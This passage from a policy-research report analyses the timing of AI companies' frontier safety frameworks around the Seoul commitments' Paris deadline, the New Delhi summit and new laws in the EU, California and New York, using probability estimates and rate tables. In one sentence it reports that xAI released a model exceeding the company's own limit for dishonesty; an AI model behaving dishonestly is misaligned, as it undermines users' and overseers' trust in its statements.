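P(X ≥ 6) = 28p⁶(1 − p)² + 8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ ≈ 0.00000055

The result is about 5.5 in 10 million, nearly all of it from the first term, the chance of exactly six.

A calculation like this is misleading if someone tests a fortnight only because they noticed it was busy. Here, the end of the window was fixed nine months ahead, when the companies agreed to the deadline. At least one observer also predicted the cluster. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post written the day Meta published, told readers to "expect several more of these in the next week" as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the deadline. Five more frameworks came out by 12 February.

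The cluster would be surprising even without a deadline to fix the window. If eight dates were picked at random from the 265 days, the chance that at least six would fall within some 14-day stretch is about 1 in 17,000.

### Uncertain dates and other windows

The February dates for Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are uncertain by a few days. The table shows how much the result changes if we drop the doubtful cases or choose a different window.

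| Version of the test | Frameworks in the window | Window as a share of the period | Chance under an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 14 days | 6 of 8 | 5.3% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Cohere removed | 5 of 7 | 5.3% | 1 in 127,000 |
| Cohere and Microsoft removed | 4 of 6 | 5.3% | 1 in 9,300 |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI removed | 2 of 4 | 5.3% | 1 in 64 |
| Window and period extended to 12 February | 6 of 8 | 6.0% | 1 in 860,000 |
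| IBM's paper of 7 February added | 7 of 9 | 5.3% | 1 in 27 million |
| Last 7 days | 5 of 8 | 2.6% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Last 30 days | 6 of 8 | 11.3% | 1 in 21,000 |

Removing all four doubtful cases weakens the result most, but it is too strict. The doubt is about which day in February these companies published, and nothing suggests that any of them published in another month. Extending the window to 12 February, by which time all six frameworks were public, is better because it allows for Cohere or Microsoft having published late without discarding what we know about them.

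xAI is a slightly different case, because the file name of its second draft has the date 20 February. If that were the first text the public could read, xAI would fall outside even the extended window. Dropping xAI from the main test has the same effect as dropping Cohere and leaves a chance of 1 in 127,000.

The seven-day window contains only five frameworks because AGORA dates Meta's to 3 February, one day before the window starts. The 30-day window contains no more frameworks than the 14-day one, because no company is known to have first published one between 12 January and 2 February. This makes the 30-day result weaker, but 1 in 21,000 is still a small chance.

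### Allowing for drafting time

Comparing the publication dates with an even spread is not quite fair, because companies need time to write a framework. A company that started in May 2024 might have had nothing to publish before the autumn, regardless of the deadline. NAVER finished within a month of signing, but it may have started earlier, and a large company with many lawyers could easily take longer.

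If none of the six February companies could have published before 1 November, they would have had 102 possible days, and the chance that all six would publish in the last 14 is (14/102)⁶, or about 1 in 150,000. If none could have published before 1 January, they would have had 41 possible days, and the chance rises to about 1 in 630.

The January assumption is generous, since it requires six companies of very different sizes to become ready at about the same time. It also partly begs the question, because if all six finished their drafts in January, the deadline may well have set their drafting schedules.

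### Six decisions or one

The calculations so far treat each publication as a separate decision. But the six February companies had all made the same promise with the same deadline, and METR had advised at least two of them, G42 and Amazon. After Meta published, the others may also have felt more pressure to follow.

At the other extreme, we could treat the six frameworks as the result of one joint decision. The three events would then be NAVER's publication, Magic's publication and the joint one. The chance that at least one of them falls in the final fortnight is 1 − (1 − p)³, or about 15%, which is high enough that the coincidence would not be worth explaining.

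Neither extreme is realistic. If the companies had acted as one, we would expect them to have published on the same day, but Meta and G42 published three days apart and xAI four days after that. Their documents also differ too much to be a joint product, since Microsoft has detailed risk ratings, Cohere rejects the idea of thresholds and xAI left its thresholds blank. Above all, four other companies that had signed the pledge in May 2024 published nothing, so signing it did not lead every company to act the same way.

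The chance is 1 in 64 if the six frameworks amount to two separate decisions, 1 in 740 if they amount to three, and 1 in 9,300 if they amount to four. We can't tell from the documents how many decisions there were, but two to four seems reasonable for companies that wrote their own texts under a common promise.

Merging the companies' publications into one decision could also correct too much. If the companies published together because they had all promised the same date, merging them discards evidence of the effect we are trying to measure. Merging is appropriate if they were mostly copying Meta, because the group could have followed Meta in any month. The right correction therefore depends partly on why they published together, which we can't determine from the dates alone.

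Drafting time and dependence between companies together weaken the evidence further. If there were only three separate decisions and no company was ready before January, the chance of all three falling in the final fortnight is about 4%. The cluster is strong evidence against an even spread from May to February, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that a few groups of companies happened to finish that winter.

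### Publication rates before and after the deadline

The binomial test covers only companies that published by the deadline. To see how unusual the fortnight was, we also need to count the companies that could have published but didn't. Of the sixteen original signatories, thirteen had no framework when they signed.

The table gives the rate at which signatories without a framework published one, per company-fortnight. A company-fortnight is two weeks in which one company had no framework. From 22 May 2024 to 27 January 2025, for example, these signatories accumulated 217 company-fortnights and only NAVER published, a rate of 1 in 217.

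| Period | Original signatories without a framework at the start | First publications | Company-fortnights | Rate per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 to 27 January 2025 | 13 | 1 | 217 | 0.5% |
| 28 January to 10 February 2025 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| 11 February to 30 November 2025 | 6 | 0 | 126 | 0% |

A signatory without a framework was about 100 times as likely to publish one in the final fortnight as in an average earlier fortnight. If Cohere published a day late, the rate for the final fortnight drops to 42%, and Cohere's framework counts as a publication on the first day of the last period instead.

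Magic is missing from the table because it had not signed the pledge when it published its framework. We can't calculate a rate for non-signatories because there is no list of those that might have published. Adding Magic alone would roughly double the rate for the first period, to about 0.9%.

The last row shows no publications in 126 company-fortnights, which by the usual 95% standard is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4% per fortnight. Even that would be only a twentieth of the rate in the fortnight before the deadline.

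#### NVIDIA and the other late signatories

NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI also lacked a framework when the deadline passed. They are not in the table because they joined the pledge only around 7 February. Including them, nine companies had no framework after the deadline, and only NVIDIA published one by the end of November. That is a publication rate of about 0.6% per fortnight, close to the rate before the final rush.

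NVIDIA published soon after the summit. METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements* includes NVIDIA's framework, so the document was public within seven weeks of the deadline. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) is labelled "Applicable from August 2025", which presumably refers to a later version. Using that version alone would date the framework at least four months too late, though the rate would still be about 0.6%.

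The total then stayed at twelve. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives that number for May, citing METR, and METR had added no further company by December. All seven companies that joined in 2025 had published their frameworks by the end of March, but a yearly count makes the growth look steady because it shows only the totals of five at the end of 2024 and twelve at the end of 2025.

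#### Why companies that never published still count

Leaving out companies such as Mistral and Inflection because they have no publication date would make the deadline look far more effective than it was. Without the six original signatories that never published, the rate in the final fortnight would be six out of six. The table would also have no period after the deadline, because no companies would be left to observe.

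The error is easy to make because many studies start from a list of published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the twelve companies that had one, which makes sense for grading documents but would be the wrong sample for measuring how often companies respond to a deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* is better suited to that question because it starts from all twenty signatories, and it counts eight of them as having broken their promise.

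Companies that still had no framework after the deadline were also unrepresentative of the original group, because they had failed to keep a public promise and some may never have intended to publish. We therefore can't infer from the low rate after February how the six companies that met the deadline would have behaved without it.

### Almost any date is near some event

The Paris deadline is a fair test because the companies agreed to it in advance. A short gap between a framework's publication and the nearest government event is much weaker evidence of a link, because governments held so many AI events in these years that a randomly chosen date would often be close to one.

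The table lists six events from 2023 to 2025, including the three summits, the White House commitments, and an American memorandum on AI and national security that METR cites in its notes. The last entry is the date on Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the company wrote for a voluntary G7 and OECD reporting scheme.

| Event | Date | Days no more than 30 days away |
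|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 61 |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | 62 |
| Seoul summit | 21–22 May 2024 | 62 |
| US national security memorandum on AI | 24 October 2024 | 61 |
| Paris summit | 10–11 February 2025 | 62 |
| Microsoft's report under the G7 scheme | 15 April 2025 | 61 |
| All six | | 369 of 1,096 (34%) |

None of these periods overlap, so together they cover about a third of the days in the three years. The summits alone cover 17%. The list includes no bills and none of the legal deadlines of 2025. Adding three more one-day events would bring the share to half, if they were far enough from the others that their periods didn't overlap.

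Anthropic's October 2024 revision illustrates the problem. The policy's first anniversary explains the timing well enough, but the revision also came out nine days before the American memorandum, so someone looking for a political explanation could find one.

The first five frameworks were not unusually close to these events. Two of them came out within 30 days of an event, compared with an average of 1.7 if the dates were random. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit, and NAVER published 26 days after it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic all published more than 30 days from the nearest event.

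With five frameworks, the chance that at least one would be published within four days of one of the six events, as Google DeepMind's was, is about 23%, even though such days make up only about 5% of the three years. The earlier estimate of 2% was for one company and the last four days before one summit, so it is fair only if we had a reason to single out that company and that summit before looking at the dates. Google DeepMind's head of governance linked the two himself, which gives us some reason to do so, and his statement is better evidence of a link than the four-day gap.

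## Publication around legal deadlines and the 2026 summit

A signatory that missed the Paris deadline faced no fine. Since then, laws requiring companies to write a framework have taken effect in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. If penalties influence companies more than promises do, those that ignored the pledge should have published once a law applied to them. Governments did not ask companies for frameworks at the New Delhi summit of February 2026, so publication dates around it can help show whether a summit alone prompts companies to publish.

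The evidence so far is limited. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each published a document for the new laws on a known date, but all three already had a framework. There is no sign that a law has led any company that missed the Paris deadline to publish its first framework, and the laws may not require most of those companies to publish one.

### Who must publish, and by when

| Source of the deadline | Who is covered | What they must do | Date | Maximum penalty |
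|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Publish a framework | 10 February 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In general, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the Code, give the EU's AI Office a framework and publish a summary where necessary | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
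| California's SB 53 | For the framework duty, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and comply with it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Publish a more detailed framework and comply with it | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

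Most of these terms come from METR's (2026) comparison of the laws, last updated on 28 July 2026. The New York penalties are in the New York State Senate's *Violations*, the section of the act that lets the attorney general sue. The European fine is in Article 101 of the AI Act.

The European rules are the hardest to compare with the Paris deadline. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, and the Code explains how they can do so, including by writing a framework. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can exempt a model above the computing threshold or include one below it. For the first year that the duty applied, the AI Office had no power to enforce it.

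The American laws are closer to the Seoul pledge because they require publication. Unlike the pledge, they also allow a company to be fined for breaking its own published framework. SB 53 was not yet in force in August 2025, when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty. It was in force by February 2026, when The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the Seoul tracker, invoked it against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, "which are now legally binding under California law", when it launched the model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was an allegation, not a ruling, but the group could not have alleged a legal violation of the Seoul commitments, because they were voluntary.

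New York's law closely follows California's SB 53, but a difference in wording may matter for vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The subjects include thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A developer must review its framework every year and publish the new text with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

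### The laws in November 2026

SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months by November 2026, but California was still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, treats which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be as decisions for the state. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California also released recommendations for further legislation on 18 November. They include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers, but do not change what developers have to publish now.

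New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

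Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework requirement begins a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to METR. From then on, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework. Neither state's deadline had passed by November 2026, so only the European and Californian dates can serve as tests.

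### Documents written for the laws

| Document | Date | Days from SB 53 taking effect | Days before EU enforcement began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | 13 before | 226 |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | 2 before | 215 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | 147 after | 66 |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, later version | In effect from 30 June 2026 | 180 after | 33 |

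The two documents that preceded California's deadline were published within two weeks of it. The governor approved the law on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), leaving companies 94 days to prepare. Anthropic published its document after 81 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Any other major developer that published a new document on time must therefore have done so in the last 13 days, as xAI did.

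If Anthropic and xAI had each picked one of the 94 days at random, the chance that both would fall in the last 14 is about 1 in 45. This supports the same conclusion as the Paris cluster but is far weaker evidence. It rests on only two documents, and 94 days is a short time to draft a legal text and have lawyers check it, compared with the 265 days the signatories had to prepare for Paris.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits the legal deadline less well, since it appeared almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI states in it that the document "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the Californian law. Until then, OpenAI presumably relied on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which had been public since April 2025, so the later date doesn't mean it had broken the law. In February, the Midas Project assumed the same when it called OpenAI's existing commitments legally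 binding.

The same thing happened before the Paris summit, when OpenAI already had a framework and published only a progress report. A deadline for having a framework, whether or not a regulator enforces it, puts little pressure on a company that already has one. Anthropic could also have relied on its existing policy, but chose to write a separate document.

The date of OpenAI's new framework fits the European calendar somewhat better. OpenAI (2026) named both SB 53 and the EU Code in its announcement and published the framework 66 days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, though that is too early to suggest a last-minute rush. xAI's second version took effect 33 days before the AI Office gained those powers and exactly six months after xAI's first version, so a half-yearly review would explain the timing equally well.

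OpenAI's document has the same title as the framework Microsoft published in February 2025, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's document is its full framework under California law, but only the public summary of a longer one under European law. Its publication date therefore doesn't show when OpenAI gave the full European version to the AI Office.

The dates for other companies are less certain. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines neared. This supports a general link with the laws, but the institute did not name the documents or give exact dates, so the table omits both companies. It is unclear whether Microsoft and Amazon wrote separate documents for the laws or relied on their frameworks from February 2025.

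#### August 2025

xAI dated its first full framework 20 August 2025, 18 days after developers had to start complying with the AI Act. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code, so it may have finished the framework more because of the new European duty than because of its old pledge. NVIDIA also labelled a version of its framework "Applicable from August 2025".

These matches are at most suggestive. xAI had already missed its own deadline of 10 May when it published in August 2025, so the timing may be a coincidence. NVIDIA's framework was public by March 2025, more than four months before the European duty began.

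### What the laws changed in the texts

Much of what the companies wrote to comply with the laws was already in their frameworks. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the framework largely reflects practices the company had followed for years. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons is nearly word for word the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and the third tier repeats the "Critical" threshold.

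This overlap is partly due to which bills became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills with the EU's rules and voluntary frameworks, found that the most ambitious American bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Companies that already have frameworks will not have to write much to comply with a law modelled on them.

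OpenAI brought back one subject, persuasion, which it had dropped from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and interference in elections. The EU Code lists that risk and SB 53 does not, so the Code is very likely why OpenAI brought it back. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it, although the Code asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk they identify. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand.

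OpenAI also adopted a legal definition of severe harm. Its new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures that SB 53 uses. These changes are better evidence of the laws' effect than the publication dates, because OpenAI had no obvious reason of its own to make them then.

Both companies kept their older frameworks alongside the new documents. Anthropic wrote that it would use the compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI similarly described its Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law. This split makes practical sense because laws define risks and computing thresholds in ways that may not suit a company's own research. But if only the compliance document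 counts as the legal framework, regulators can't fine a company for breaking promises in its voluntary policy.

### Companies that ignored the Paris deadline

Nine signatories had no framework when the Paris summit opened. One of them, NVIDIA, published its framework within seven weeks, before any of the laws applied. The European rules, which were only months away, may have influenced the timing, but NVIDIA had also just signed a pledge that was already due.

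None of the other eight companies had a framework by December 2025, four months after the European duty began. Mistral and Zhipu still hadn't published a full framework by June 2026, five months after California's SB 53 took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. The latest dated evidence for the remaining six is from December 2025, so we can't tell whether the Californian law affected them.

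The American laws require a framework only from companies that pass both the computing and revenue thresholds. IBM and Samsung have ample revenue, but they may not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Inflection, 01.AI and several of the others probably fall short on revenue. Companies that don't have to publish a framework provide no evidence about whether a legal duty works better than a pledge.

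Mistral should be the best test, because it is a French company and the European rules have a computing threshold ten times lower and no minimum revenue. But there are three problems with using it:

- It is unclear which of Mistral's models, if any, the AI Office treats as covered.
- Because the Code doesn't always require publication, Mistral could have complied fully without the public seeing anything.
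- The AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence.

The pledge and the laws applied to largely different groups. The Seoul commitments brought in twenty companies of very different sizes, some of which had never written about severe risks. The framework duties in the American laws apply to a handful of large developers, most of which had kept the pledge. How companies respond to the laws is therefore fair evidence of whether those with frameworks will revise them or write new ones by a deadline, but it tells us little about whether reluctant companies will write their first.

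New York's deadline won't do much to fix this, because the law's thresholds are the same as California's. But companies have about as much notice as they had with the Seoul pledge, with 280 days between the signing of the final version of the law and the day it takes effect. New York requires more detail than California, so a group of revisions in the last two weeks of December 2026 would suggest that companies also wait for a legal deadline when they have plenty of time.

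### The New Delhi summit

No company had an outstanding obligation to publish a framework when the New Delhi summit took place, from 16 to 20 February 2026. If the summits themselves had prompted the earlier publications, for instance through press coverage, we would expect some new frameworks around the New Delhi summit too.

| Summit | What companies owed on frameworks | First frameworks in the 14 days before it opened |
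|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Nothing promised; the government had asked for safety policies | 0 |
| Seoul | Nothing | 1 (Google DeepMind) |
| Paris | A framework, for every signatory | Up to 6 (Cohere possibly later), including the opening day |
| New Delhi | Nothing | None known |

On its face, the table suggests that the deadline mattered, not the summits. Paris is the only summit with more than one new framework, and the only one at which frameworks were due.

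However, the New Delhi result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only eight signatories still had no framework at the end of 2025. Between the Seoul pledge and the last two weeks before Paris, about 0.5% of the signatories without a framework published one every two weeks. At that rate, we would expect 0.04 frameworks from eight companies in any two weeks, so we would usually see none. If New Delhi had raised the rate to the 50% seen just before Paris, we would expect four. We can be fairly confident that it didn't have an effect that large, but a summit that doubled or tripled the usual rate would probably also have produced no new frameworks.

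The eight companies had also ignored a deadline they had agreed to, which was the strongest push so far, so they were unlikely to publish for a summit with a different agenda. Revisions are a better way to look for a summit's effect, because companies with frameworks can issue a new version whenever they like. Google DeepMind did so six days before the Paris summit, though it had no obligation to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest candidate around the New Delhi summit.

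### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit closed. Version 3.0 was the policy's first major rewrite since October 2024. In the announcement, Anthropic explains the changes at length but does not mention the summit.

Anthropic's main reason was that the original design had stopped working well. The company had expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, it would have clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial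 to resolve the question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic gave two further reasons. It described an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. It also doubted that one company acting alone could meet the requirements for its most capable future models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

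Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets out goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on, though it says these are not "hard commitments". The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, with outside review in some circumstances.

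These reasons better explain why Anthropic wanted a new policy in early 2026 than why it published on that Tuesday. Anthropic comes closest to explaining the timing when it says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. That would make its models' progress the deadline, but Anthropic doesn't say how close they were to those levels.

The date is weak evidence of a link with the New Delhi summit. METR lists seven revisions of Anthropic's policy between October 2024 and May 2026, three of them in the three months after version 3.0. A company that revises its policy this often will sometimes do so near a summit by chance. If the seven revisions had been spread at random between the first version and the end of May 2026, there would be about a 27% chance of at least one falling during one of the four summits or within four days of it.

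Publishing after a summit is also an unlikely way to benefit from it. Google DeepMind published shortly before the Seoul and Paris summits, in time for its documents to be part of the discussion. Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February, after the delegates had left New Delhi. One conjecture is that it waited on purpose, to avoid loosening some of its commitments in front of an international audience. Criticism was a real prospect, since the Future of Life Institute later recommended that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0. A date near a summit can thus easily support opposite explanations.

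Brookings described the New Delhi agenda as moving from safety towards the spread of AI, much like the political shift that Anthropic complained about. The same change in government priorities could explain both why the summit asked for no frameworks and why Anthropic gave up parts of its old one, without either event having caused the other.

California's law is a more plausible influence on the timing. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as examples of governments starting to require frameworks. SB 53 had taken effect 54 days earlier. In December, Anthropic had moved its legal obligations into a separate document, so it could then rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the text it had designated for California to enforce. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason, and it may have planned the rewrite long before the law passed, but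 it would explain why the separate document came first.

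## What the timing can and cannot show about causes

Companies published a cluster of first frameworks before the Paris summit, when they owed them, and none that we know of before the New Delhi summit, when they didn't. It is natural to conclude that the Paris deadline was the cause. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Companies had a deadline of 10 February 2025.
2. They knew about it.
3. First publications clustered shortly before it.
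4. First publications nearly stopped after it.
5. Therefore the deadline caused the publications.

Steps 1 to 4 are well supported. The companies that were due to publish a framework had signed the text that set the deadline. OpenAI had no framework due, but it was also keeping track of the commitments. Three days before the summit, it wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments made at previous summits" (OpenAI, 2025). If companies were equally likely to publish at any time, their dates would very rarely cluster this closely, and only NVIDIA published its first framework after the summit.

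Step 5 also requires assuming that nothing else would have produced the same dates. It could mean either that the deadline determined when companies published or whether they published at all.

### Timing effect and adoption effect

A deadline has a timing effect if it changes when a company publishes something it would have published anyway. It has an adoption effect if the company would otherwise have published nothing.

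Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, signed the Seoul commitments and published their first frameworks on 10 February 2025. Alder had started drafting in March 2024 because it was worried about its own models. It planned to publish in April 2025, but its lawyers finished two months early to meet the Seoul deadline. Birch had no such plans. It signed because its competitors were signing, assigned two employees to write a framework in December 2024, and published what they wrote. Without the pledge, Alder would still have had a framework by the summer, but Birch would never have produced one.

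We couldn't tell the two companies apart using the public record. They published on the same day, and both could truthfully write that they were keeping a promise made in Seoul. The lull after the summit doesn't help either, because it fits both cases. If the February companies were like Alder, the deadline had brought forward publications that would otherwise have come later. If they were like Birch, the remaining companies had no new reason to publish.

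How much the pledge achieved depends heavily on this difference. Of the twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had published before they made the pledge, and eight published afterwards. Without the pledge, there would have been about twelve frameworks by then if all eight were like Alder, and four if all eight were like Birch.

The dates are good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published. Six companies from three countries, with very different products, published within about ten days of one another, and few other causes could explain such close timing. Concern about dangerous models or pressure from customers builds up over months and differs from company to company. But the deadline may have delayed some of them, since a company that finished its framework in October 2024 could have waited four months without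 breaking its promise.

To judge whether the pledge led more companies to adopt frameworks, we have to look beyond the cluster, for example at the pace of publication before the pledge. In the eight months between Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul summit, two of the other fifteen original signatories published a framework. At that rate, about two of the remaining thirteen would have published by the Paris deadline, but seven did, counting Cohere. This suggests that some companies would not have published by then without the pledge. But a rate based on two publications is unreliable, and the practice might have spread faster in the second year anyway. At three times the earlier rate, about five of the thirteen would have published by the deadline.

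Some companies' conduct also suggests adoption. Microsoft wrote that its framework had its "genesis" in the commitments. Cohere wrote a framework despite doubting the research behind most frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all answered the British request in 2023 but still had no frameworks more than a year later.

Whether an effect counts as timing or adoption can also depend on when we stop counting. Developers covered by the European rules needed a documented approach to severe risks by August 2025, and the largest ones needed a public framework under Californian law by January 2026. For a company covered by both, the pledge may have brought publication forward by less than eleven months. That counts as an adoption effect if we stop in the summer of 2025, but as a timing effect if we continue to the end of January 2026. For a smaller company that neither law covers, the effect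 of the pledge could be permanent.

### Other explanations for the dates

Each rival explanation predicts a different pattern of first publications.

| Main cause | Before the Paris deadline | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline | A rush in the last weeks | Few |
| Imitation of rivals | A gradual rise from late 2023 | More, because there are more examples to follow |
| The summit as a publicity occasion | Some before every summit, including from companies that owe nothing | Some before New Delhi |
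| Anticipation of law | Few, with legal duties still months away | A rise before August 2025 and January 2026 |
| Advancing model capabilities | Each company at its own time, the most advanced first | More, as other companies' models catch up |
| Work by METR and other advisers | After contact with advisers, on no particular date | More, as advisers reach more companies |

Imitation fits the early dates fairly well. OpenAI published 90 days after Anthropic, and NAVER published 31 days after Google DeepMind, with nearly the same triggers for repeating its tests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI, write that eleven companies followed Anthropic and that many modelled their frameworks on its policy. They don't give evidence for each company, but the resemblances between the documents make the claim credible. OpenAI also kept learning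 from its competitors, and thanked "industry peers" for their insights when it revised its framework in April 2025.

Imitation explains the February dates poorly. Anthropic's policy had been public for almost 17 months by then, and Meta's framework for only about a week, which is too short for another company to write its own. At most, Meta's example could have encouraged a company with a finished draft to release it. By the end of the summit, companies had eleven frameworks to copy, more than ever before, but only NVIDIA added another.

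The publicity explanation is harder to separate from the deadline, because the Seoul commitments set the deadline at a summit. Publicity accounts well for what companies published when they had no obligation to do so. Google DeepMind published shortly before both Seoul and Paris, and OpenAI wrote in its February report that it looked forward to "engaging with world leaders and civil society groups in Paris". But if publicity were the main cause, we would expect some first frameworks just before Bletchley or New Delhi, and we know of none. Publicity may instead have helped give the deadline its force, since a company that missed it did so while governments and journalists were watching. We could have tested this if the deadline had not coincided with a summit.

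Expected laws give a company a reason to write a framework, but they don't explain why companies published in February 2025, when the European duty was almost six months away and California had not passed its law. If companies were mainly preparing for these laws, first publications should have increased during the summer and autumn, but METR's count stayed at twelve. Expected laws may better explain why large developers were willing to sign the pledge, since they would probably need a framework before long.

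Anticipation also makes it harder to compare publications before and after the pledge. Google DeepMind probably knew what it was about to sign when it published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. If so, the framework may partly be an effect of the coming pledge. A comparison that divides publications at 21 May 2024 would count it as unaffected by the pledge.

The most capable developers published first, as we would expect if companies were responding to their own models. Companies also had new reasons for concern in the months around the Paris deadline. METR reports that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models medium risk because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. OpenAI also found that its deep research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats, at least before OpenAI added safeguards. News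 like this could have prompted several companies to act at about the same time.

But the six companies that published in February did not all have models at this level, and the models kept improving after the summit. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, the stricter protections it had promised for more dangerous models. If capabilities had been the main reason companies published, we would expect more of them to have published their first framework that spring.

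METR's work helps explain which companies published first and what their frameworks contain. METR published its first comparison of frameworks in August 2024, which gave companies a list of common elements six months before the deadline. But advisers don't give a company a reason to publish on a particular day. G42 and Amazon may have asked METR for help because the deadline was approaching. In that case, METR's advice was part of how the deadline led them to publish, rather than a competing explanation.

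Several of these explanations can be true of one company. Microsoft had its pledge to keep, OpenAI's risk ratings to build on and European rules to prepare for. If Microsoft would have published nothing without the pledge, and could not have written its framework in time without OpenAI's example, then both causes were necessary and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the framework was due to each. We can still say that the deadline best explains the week of publication and that OpenAI's example best explains the risk ratings.

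### The deadline depended on earlier frameworks

The deadline and the influence of other companies are hard to separate as causes, because companies with frameworks helped create the practice that the Seoul commitments adopted. ARC Evals introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first example. A month later, in its press release before Bletchley, the UK government called responsible capability scaling "something several are already putting into action". OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. By May 2024, governments could ask sixteen companies to promise frameworks like those that three of them had already published.

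Companies could therefore influence their peers through a government pledge. When Amazon published a framework to keep its promise, it was also indirectly following Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If we credit every February framework to the pledge and look for peer influence only among the others, we will underestimate how much the earlier frameworks mattered.

This is close to what Anthropic wanted. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic recalled hoping that policies like its own would become "voluntary industry standards or go on to inform AI laws". It had also hoped that evidence from its capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to require similar safeguards. Oddly, Anthropic's list of its successes included the laws in California, New York and Europe but not the Seoul commitments, under which far more companies promised a framework.

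Companies that already had frameworks also had a commercial reason to want a common pledge. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's later argument that a developer falls behind if it slows down for safety while its competitors don't. A promise by thirteen other companies to write similar rules would ease that problem a little. No public evidence shows who proposed the Seoul text or its deadline, so we can't say whether the three companies pushed for them or merely agreed.

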